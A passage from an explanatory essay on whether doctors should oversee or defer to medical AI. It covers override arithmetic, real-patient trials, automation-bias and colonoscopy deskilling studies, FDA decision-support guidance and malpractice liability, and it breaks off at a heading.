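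The standard rises steeply as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 99. Emanuel gave Southwick the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, and argued that a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The algebra supports his argument, because the AI would make one mistake in 1,000 cases, and even a doctor who always caught it would have to spoil fewer than one in 999 right answers to improve on the AI.

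However, a doctor can improve an AI's results even when the AI is the better of the two. Suppose the doctor alone would get only 700 of the 1,000 cases right, far fewer than the AI. The results still improve if the doctor changes 10 of the AI's right answers to wrong ones but corrects 30 of its wrong ones. Whether a doctor helps depends on knowing when to overrule the AI. The experiments in the meta-analysis suggest that people often don't know, but that finding applies to the people and tasks studied, and training or a better screen might change it.

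The hospital can also choose which answers the doctor reviews. Suppose the AI marks 200 of the 1,000 cases as uncertain, and 80 of its 100 mistakes are among them. The same doctor, with the same 30% and 6.7% rates, reviews only those 200.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Doctor spoils | Doctor repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is unsure (200 cases) | 120 | 80 | 8 | 24 |
| AI is confident (800 cases) | 780 | 20 | 52 | 6 |

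If the doctor reviews only the unsure cases, 900 − 8 + 24 = 916 answers are right, compared with 870 when the doctor reviews everything. The doctor is still 4.5 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, but that is easily enough to help among the unsure cases, where the AI has only 1.5 right answers for each wrong one. McLaughlin and Spiess give similar advice for the reverse situation, in which the AI should speak up only where the person needs help. Reviewing only the unsure cases fails if the AI is confident when it is wrong, because those mistakes stay among the 800 cases that nobody checks.

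Counting right answers also treats every mistake as equally serious, but as with the ten apixaban overrides, some matter more to patients than others. The doctor who changes 60 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 30 wrong ones still does good overall if the average correction helps a patient more than twice as much as the average new error hurts one. The studies of diagnosis mostly counted answers, so they cannot show whether that happens.

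Doctors may also override too little. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the specialist has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy, and if the tool is right, the override harms the patient. In the terms of the first section, *c* is large, which may discourage doctors from correcting the tool's mistakes as well as from overriding it when it is right.

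Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that having a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility from developers to doctors and is not a dependable safeguard. Emanuel also thinks the safeguard is weak, but he worries that doctors will resist the AI, while Toro-Tobon and colleagues worry that doctors will give in to it. Both can happen in the same hospital, since *r* can be too low while *s* is too high.

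### Evidence from real patients

Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely heavily on a study by Dan Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 online urgent care visits at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. An AI questioned patients in a structured chat and recommended treatment before a physician saw them. Reviewers rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians', according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). They rated the AI's recommendation better in 20.8% of visits and the physician's better in 11.3%.

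In a reply published in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler stress that the physicians did worse even though they had access to the AI's recommendations. But Zeltzer and colleagues did not know whether the physicians had looked at the recommendations. If many had not, the study mostly compares AI with doctors working alone. The reviewers also knew which recommendations came from the AI, and they judged the advice, not how the patients fared. The study is still useful evidence because the AI got its facts from real patients.

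This answers part of Wachter's objection. He accepts that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts, and even that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But patients usually don't know which facts matter, so he thinks a doctor has to draw them out. He cites an Oxford study, published in February 2026, in which about 1,300 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. When language models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When participants described the scenarios to the models in their own words, the participants identified a relevant condition only about a third of the time.

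Emanuel and Baker-Butler call the Oxford study bad because its participants were describing somebody else's illness. A participant might read about the worst headache of someone's life and type "bad headache", but Emanuel and Baker-Butler think a person in that much pain would not. This is a reasonable criticism, but the AMIE consultations they cite against the study used actors as patients. The actors had studied their parts, so they probably gave clearer answers than the Oxford participants did or real patients would.

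Real patients also hold things back. In *The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) recalls a woman with abdominal pain whom she saw as a medical student. Her supervisor repeated her questions, then noticed the woman looking at the floor and asked what was worrying her. The woman's sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer. Chida had missed this when she took the history, although it did not change the likely diagnosis. An AI that always asked about cancer in the family might have learned this sooner, but one that only read typed answers could not have noticed where the woman was looking.

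The same is true of the earlier examples. The record of the woman with atrial fibrillation did not mention her black stools, but an AI that interviewed her could have asked about them. This removes part of the case for having doctors decide, which has often rested on what the record leaves out. However, the AI would not have known about the crackles in the lungs of the man with heart failure unless somebody with a stethoscope had reported them.

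Between April and November 2025, 98 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess typed their symptoms to a later version of AMIE before an urgent primary care appointment, while a doctor watched each conversation. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety. They noted one invented fact and clarified something in five cases. According to Libnanews' *AMIE*, the patient's eventual diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases and among its first seven in 90%. Reviewers thought the physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, though AMIE had no medical record or physical examination. The study suggests that AI can safely take a history under supervision, but AMIE did not decide on anyone's treatment.

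Even good decisions about diagnosis and treatment may not make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji says decades of quality improvement in medicine have shown that doing better on measured steps does not necessarily mean better care. Some widely adopted measures, possibly including the American sepsis measure SEP-1, had only weak evidence behind them. Ranji thinks AI studies repeat the mistake of relying on such measures when they score history-taking, diagnosis or agreement with guidelines. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where decision support from a language model improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

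The Kenyan trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so it is not evidence against AI acting alone. But it is the only one of these studies that randomised real patients' care and measured whether a language model's advice helped them. Clinicians with AI produced better paperwork, but their patients' health was no better, perhaps because the clinicians ignored good advice or because most primary care patients recover regardless of the treatment plan.

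None of these studies randomly assigned real patients to AI alone or to AI with a doctor who could correct it, which is the comparison the JAMA article is about. The article acknowledges that few studies took place in real care. Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment holds such studies back. Microsoft plans a study in which patients at Beth Israel Deaconess will talk directly to its system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent physicians.

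A hospital could get closer to an answer without permanently handing any decisions to the AI. It could record the AI's choice before the doctor makes one. When the two choices differ and both seem safe, it could decide at random which to follow. Comparing outcomes between the two groups of patients would show directly whether the doctor's overrides helped.

### Is medicine more than its tasks?

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the studies behind the JAMA article were unblinded simulations and that some contradicted its conclusion. According to TecnoAndroid, Emanuel replied that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the forecast was about the next four. That is a fair answer to criticism of today's models, but it doesn't address the objection about simulations, because better results on written cases wouldn't show how a model performs with real patients.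 The cardiologist Eric Topol also commented that the claim "remains unproven".

Whyte's other objection, which does not depend on the evidence, is that medicine is not a collection of tasks. He made it on LinkedIn, where he wrote that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks". He also asked Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room.

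The AMA set out its view more fully in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework released in the same week as the JAMA article. It gives physicians five lasting responsibilities: to preserve trust through human connection, to exercise and promote clinical judgement, to lead changes in medical practice, to oversee the use of technology, and to advance the profession. The framework makes the decision-maker model official policy and calls on physicians to weigh evidence and competing risks and make decisions that fit each patient's circumstances and goals.

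The framework is less rigid than Whyte's remarks because, under it, some of physicians' current work would move to other staff, patients or technology. But it assigns clinical judgement to physicians without offering evidence that patients do better as a result. It also claims that patients will always depend on physicians for judgement that technology cannot supply, which the JAMA article disputes. The framework would be more persuasive if it named the decisions for which a physician's involvement has helped and those for which it has not.

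Wachter makes a more specific argument, which he calls the doorman fallacy. People once expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. A hospital that replaced a doctor with software for the five tasks might discover too late what else the doctor did.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping doctors in charge, unlike keeping a doorman, leads to deaths. They compare it to letting people keep driving cars with automatic safety features, which by their account kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. They add that American doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living at home receive drugs listed as generally unsuitable for their age group.

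These figures show that the present system does a lot of harm, and that its defenders can't treat it as the safe choice. But they don't show how AI would do with the same patients. Some of the listed prescriptions will also be reasonable exceptions, as some drug alert overrides were. And a clinic could let AI make a decision without sending its doctors away. If Wachter is right about the unnoticed work, the clinic could leave the prescribing to AI and keep someone to notice that a patient is looking at the floor, provided that this person could act on it.

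Many patients have no doctor for AI to replace. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an emergency physician writes that cost and the shortage of doctors leave most Americans choosing between AI and nothing. The physician is another interested party, having joined a company that uses AI to provide care, but gives familiar examples, such as people who run out of an essential drug and can't get a refill. The physician also reports that only 1% of people with heart failure receive the recommended combination of drugs, and that the federal government is seeking proposals for AI to manage the disease independently.

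For these patients, an AI could be worse than a good doctor and still do a great deal of good, even if a doctor's corrections would improve its answers. This argument for autonomous AI is stronger than the one in JAMA because it rests on a much weaker premise. It applies only where the alternative really is no care, so it gives no reason to take the final decision away from a doctor who is already seeing the patient.

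## Wrong advice and lost skill

Under the technician-executor model, a doctor should normally carry out the software's recommendation, and the hospital counts it against her when she doesn't. But the hospital also expects her to notice when the software is wrong, and it is hard to do both. She may accept an answer she could have recognised as wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information should have led to a different decision. Or, after years of accepting right answers, she may lose the ability to recognise a wrong one, which is a form of deskilling.

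### Physicians shown wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half.

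Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored its reasoning on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The trial used only six cases, so the size of the effect may depend on which cases and errors the researchers chose. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover.

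The physicians resisted much of the wrong advice. Those given error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the flawed set. If the second group also got 90.5% right on its three unaltered cases, it got about 62% right on the altered ones. Some of these physicians may have spotted the error, and others may never have opened the recommendation. The course did not fully protect them from wrong advice, but because there was no untrained group, nobody can tell whether it helped.

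*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

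### Wrong advice from machines and from people

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu objected that Qazi and colleagues had measured the ordinary effect of wrong information, which is not specific to machines. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter can mislead a doctor too. The objection is sound, because every physician in the trial knew the advice came from ChatGPT, so the trial could not show how they would have responded to the same advice from a person.

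Researchers could settle the matter by giving physicians identical recommendations, some right and some wrong, and telling half the physicians that a language model wrote them and the other half that a senior colleague did. Suppose that wrong advice lowers scores by 14 points when physicians think it came from a model. If it lowers them just as much when they think it came from a colleague, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right. If it lowers them by only 6 points, the other 8 are due to the belief that a machine wrote the advice. The effect of wording would need a separate test, since a language model may write more fluently and confidently than a colleague.

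Such a trial should also include physicians who get no advice. The 14-point gap in Qazi's trial combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that right advice would have given. If unaided physicians would also have scored 73% on these cases, the flawed set did not lower their scores. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were alone.

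Whether the doctor would have believed a colleague just as readily makes no difference to the patient, though it does affect what a hospital should do. If doctors defer to everyone, warning them about AI in particular will achieve little, and the hospital should ask whether the AI is wrong more often than the colleagues it replaces. But a fault in widely used software can mislead doctors in many hospitals on the same day, while a colleague's mistaken belief affects only the patients that colleague advises on.

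Qazi's group then tried to help physicians decide when to doubt a model's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating shown with a traffic light and supplied by three other language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

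This is a useful result, but the physicians were partly relying on three more models to decide when to distrust the first. This check will fail when all the models make the same mistake. In both trials, the physicians who received errors got wrong advice half the time, which is far more often than a hospital would tolerate. If only one recommendation in a hundred were wrong, many of the warnings would be false alarms, and doctors might learn to ignore them as they do drug alerts.

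### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Evidence on deskilling comes mostly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI for colonoscopy analyzes the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

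Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. All had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, after which the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre.

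Before AI was introduced, endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference was 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

This kind of comparison does not separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, with and without AI. Busier endoscopists may have hurried, and nobody had recorded how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for age and sex did not shrink the difference, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

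Chance may have contributed too. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. A centre that finds unusually many adenomas in one three-month period tends to find fewer in the next, whatever equipment it uses.

Another reason for doubt is that endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, below the 28.4% rate before they had AI, though this difference could be due to chance. If they had only lost unaided skill, one would expect detection with AI to have fallen less. A change in the patients or the pace of work would lower detection both with and without AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned to that group.

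Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. People with decades of practice would probably not forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. Someone used to waiting for the AI's box may look less carefully when the AI is off. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. Such a habit might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

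The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), so the missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

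*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian endoscopists, who each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

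The researchers found no sign of lost skill. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the detection rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a fall of about five percentage points is still possible. The seven less experienced endoscopists improved while they had AI, then returned to about their starting level after its removal. This last comparison adjusts for differences between the endoscopists, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

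| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish figures are for adenomas and the Norwegian ones for polyps of at least 5 mm, so only the changes within a row are comparable. If the Polish endoscopists mainly missed tiny adenomas, the Norwegian measure would not have detected the same problem. The Norwegian trial also had no control group and instead compared different periods. Its less experienced endoscopists gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

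Pedersen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be temporary. This fits the idea that the Poles had lost attention rather than skill, but fits less well with a study from Japan. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues describe a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years, so its doctors also kept working both with and without AI. In 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but points out that it comes from one hospital and that developers of the AI were on the research team.

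Together, these studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill is unlikely in experienced endoscopists. They do not show whether doctors pay less attention on days when the AI is off. A better trial would randomly assign some centres to use AI, then compare examinations done without AI at those centres with examinations at centres that never had it.

A study in American veterans' hospitals came close to this design. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) report that randomly chosen hospitals received AI while others waited. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points. But the study did not measure how doctors with access to AI performed without it, and Dominitz and colleagues say the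 risk of deskilling remains undetermined.

A gain of that size could outweigh a considerable loss. If we take the Polish fall of 6.0 points at face value, and AI is unavailable for a share *p* of examinations, patients as a whole are worse off only if 6.0*p* > 4.9(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is more than 45%. At a hospital whose software fails one day in a hundred, *p* would be about 1%.

However, doctors need their own skill even when the AI is working. In the American study, AI did not improve the detection of other growths, such as sessile serrated lesions, which are often flat and hard to see but can also become cancer. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that endoscopists who watch for the software's boxes will miss whatever it doesn't mark. The American results are mildly reassuring, because AI was not associated with finding fewer of these growths.

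### Should trainees struggle first?

Experienced endoscopists learned to find polyps before AI existed, but a trainee who starts with AI may never learn to do it alone. *Ontological deskilling* (2026) reviews the common explanation that when software takes over a task, trainees lose the chance to repeat it, be corrected and consolidate what they have learned. An editorial on the American study, described in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), warns that AI could be a crutch that hides a trainee's weakness until somebody takes it away.

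The clearest experiment on learning comes from software engineering. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly at diagnosing errors, which is the skill a person needs to check a machine's work. However, the trial used only one short task, and an assistant that writes code does more of the learner's thinking than a box on a screen, which points out something the learner has missed, much as a teacher would.

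Pedersen and colleagues conclude the opposite and would give trainees priority for AI, because they benefit most. With AI, the less experienced Norwegians found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations, compared with 31.9% before. If AI caused that difference, making trainees learn without it would mean missing such polyps in about eight more patients out of every hundred. But these endoscopists had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it provides little evidence about complete beginners.

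Levartovsky and Kopylov propose formal tests of competence and regular sessions with the AI off. A teaching hospital could reduce the risk to patients by having a supervisor watch these sessions, or by letting trainees search recorded examinations and then showing them what the software marked.

In diagnosis, struggling first has a much smaller downside, because a trainee can write down an answer before reading the AI's. But people get attached to their answers. In Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment on caring for injured children, participants who had the wrong answer usually kept it after seeing a correct recommendation. Answering first protects learning, but it could therefore make doctors worse at using good advice, unless their training also teaches them to change their minds.

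Nobody has tested these arrangements properly. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which piloted a chatbot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that little research exists on automation bias at this stage of training. A useful trial would randomly assign beginners to use AI from the start or only after a set number of unaided cases. A year later, it would test both groups without AI, with AI, and with AI that was sometimes wrong. The third test matters most for the executor's job because it measures whether the doctor can still catch the AI's mistakes.

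### Skills that a machine performs better

In an interview for Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Robert Wachter raised the more basic question of whether it matters if doctors lose these skills. Technology has made many medical skills obsolete, and few people miss them. Eighteenth-century doctors examined the heart without a stethoscope, which doctors today would struggle to do. One clinician interviewed for *Utopia versus dystopia* (Aquino, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) said that pathologists once mixed their own reagents, but now a machine does the test and they advise on the result.

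Aquino and colleagues interviewed 72 people who develop, use or regulate medical AI. A few thought no clinical skill was special enough to preserve, and a few thought automating any clinical work would degrade it. Most wanted to automate some tasks, typically those they saw as simple, repetitive, tedious or low in prestige. Simplicity and repetition are sensible criteria because they affect how well a machine will do the task, but prestige is not, since a dull task may be the one where a patient most needs a person to notice a software error.

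Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, told Rosenbluth that AI differs from the stethoscope because it needs long-term human oversight. Developers train an algorithm on data from one period, and it can perform worse as patients and equipment change. People may also be unable to recover a skill when they need it. Lenharo describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and, when it was taken away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

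Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter about the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to something else. An endoscopist who puts less effort into scanning each frame could put more into exposing the folds of the bowel, which can hide polyps from both the endoscopist and the software. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or misleading. They recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling practice with the AI off.

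Ahmad's argument is a good reason for some doctors to keep the skill, but not for all of them to. A hospital could have a small group of endoscopists who regularly work without AI review a sample of everyone else's recordings. It could also track cancers that appear after a clear colonoscopy, which would reveal some failures the reviewers had missed. These checks would detect an algorithm that was slowly getting worse, but too late for a patient whose polyp the software had just missed. If the hospital wants the doctor in the room to catch that mistake, it has to pay for her to keep practising without AI. Otherwise, it should stop counting her approval as a safety check.

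## Laws that require a doctor to decide

American law usually requires a doctor to approve the software's decisions, even though a hospital may conclude that the approval adds nothing. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Federal law also exempts some decision-support software from regulatory review, on the understanding that a doctor can check its advice. When a patient sues, the court asks what a reasonable doctor would have done. These laws all rest on the decision-maker model, and they apply even to tools whose designers expect the doctor to click "accept".

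### When software counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include much of the software that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support, so developers can sell it without the FDA's clearance or approval. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

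- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

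The last condition comes close to writing the decision-maker model into law. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software, which facts about the patient it used, and which were missing. The agency assumes that nobody has time to review all this in an emergency, so software for urgent decisions does not qualify.

In effect, the exemption replaces the regulator's check with the doctor's. That is reasonable if the doctor does check, but the test concerns only what the developer intends and what the software shows. A doctor with ninety seconds per patient may never open the explanation, and the software would still qualify. None of the guidance's examples depends on how many clicks it takes to reject a recommendation. A tool could therefore qualify even if the hospital using it treats its doctors as executors.

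### A guideline reminder and an opaque risk score

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software reminds doctors to order a haemoglobin A1c test, which reflects average blood glucose over the past few months, for patients with diabetes. The software checks the diagnosis and the date of the last test in the patient's record against a guideline. It meets the first three conditions because it uses ordinary medical information and makes a recommendation to a professional. If the reminder cites the guideline and shows that the last test was fourteen months ago, the doctor can check the reasoning in seconds, and she may know that the patient had the test at another clinic last week.

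Suppose a program reduces a patient's record to a single figure, such as a 23% risk of a heart attack within ten years, and doesn't show which entries it used. The doctor can't tell whether it counted a smoking habit the patient gave up long ago, so the program fails the fourth condition. The FDA describes a similar failure in a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites but don't tell the doctor which parts of the record it uses or which variables influenced the recommendation.

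Software that fails the test isn't banned, but the FDA treats it as a device and may require evidence before its developer can sell it. The opaque score could easily be more accurate than one that a doctor can check, but the exemption is based on whether a doctor is in a position to catch a tool's mistakes, not on how accurate the tool is.

### Single recommendations in 2022 and 2026

In the 2022 version of *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA interpreted the third condition strictly. Software could qualify if it offered a list of options but not if it gave one specific answer, because the agency considered that a single answer directed the doctor instead of supporting her. The FDA was concerned about automation bias, which it thought more likely when a doctor sees one answer than several.

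The agency also counted any risk score for a specific disease as a specific answer. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, a pre-filled order for apixaban would have failed, but the decision-maker's screen would have failed too, because it showed her estimated risks of stroke and bleeding. Oddly, a ranked list of treatments without those estimates could have qualified, although it would have given the doctor less information. A developer could also have tried to avoid regulation by adding a second option that hardly anyone should choose.

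Law firms criticised the FDA's 2022 approach as narrower than Congress had intended. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022) adds that the FDA had dropped its 2019 draft's distinction between software that "drives" a doctor's management of the patient and software that merely "informs" it.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy so that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, and software that estimates long-term cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The policy does not cover software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours.

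| Software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of treatments, with its basis shown | Exempt | Exempt |
| Single recommendation, with its basis shown, where no other option is appropriate | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Long-term risk score, with its basis shown | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Opaque risk score | Device | Device |
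| Sepsis alert | Device | Device |

The change is smaller in law than in practice. As Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out, the FDA did not change its reading of the statute. It only announced that it would not enforce its requirements for some products, and it could reverse that policy. It also did not define "clinically appropriate". For the woman with atrial fibrillation, apixaban may look like the only sensible choice because her record does not mention her black stools. If developers judge appropriateness from the record alone, they will sometimes be most confident about patients whose records omit an important fact.

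In its 2026 policy, the FDA kept a shorter discussion of automation bias in its explanation of the fourth condition, although Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) reports that the agency removed it. The FDA did cut the claim that a single answer makes the bias more likely. That claim was plausible, but the experiment on injured children suggests that an explicit recommendation can also help doctors. The 2026 policy seems better on this point, provided that the doctor can actually review the advice.

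### Following and departing from advice

When a patient is harmed, the main question in a malpractice case is usually whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent doctor would have given. A tool's regulatory status does not settle who is to blame. The software's advice is part of the evidence, but following it is not a complete defence, and a doctor who departs from it is not automatically negligent.

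| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it | The patient usually does well, and a lawsuit is unlikely | The patient may come to harm, and the doctor has to explain why she did not notice the mistake |
| The doctor departs from it | The patient may come to harm, and the record shows that the software had given the right advice | The patient usually does well, and a lawsuit is unlikely |

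Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, warns that doctors could face liability both for relying on a mistaken AI and for failing to use an accurate one. But experiments suggest that jurors judge doctors more harshly for departing from correct advice than for following incorrect advice.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults two hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. They randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. When the AI had found it, 72.9% of participants judged the radiologist liable, according to *AI Radiology Reduces Errors and Transparency Reduces Lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells AI software for radiology. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability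 perception* reports that participants were less likely to find the radiologist liable when the radiologist and the AI had agreed. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing an abnormality could be legally worse for radiologists who use AI than for those who don't.

In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor's treatment decision. An AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting a recommendation of standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way. Doctors who assume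 that standard care will always protect them may therefore misjudge how jurors would react.

These participants read short summaries by themselves, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive a judge's instructions and argue with one another. Most injured patients also never sue. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to a doctor's chance of losing a case. The difference between the situations is more believable, because the cases were otherwise similar.

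A small calculation shows how such a difference could affect treatment. Suppose a doctor disagrees with the software, and let *q* be the probability, in her honest opinion, that the software is right. If the two possible mistakes would harm the patient equally, she should follow the software only when *q* is above 0.5. Now suppose that jurors would blame her 73% of the time for wrongly departing from the advice but 50% of the time for wrongly following it. (The first figure is close to Bernstein's result, and the second is invented.) Departing carries a risk of blame of 0.73*q*, and following carries a risk of 0.5(1 − *q*). Following is safer for her whenever

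0.73*q* > 0.5(1 − *q*), or *q* > 0.41.

If *q* is 0.45, the doctor thinks the software is probably wrong but follows it to protect herself. Her fear of blame is part of *c*, the burden of departing from a recommendation.

### Recorded disagreement

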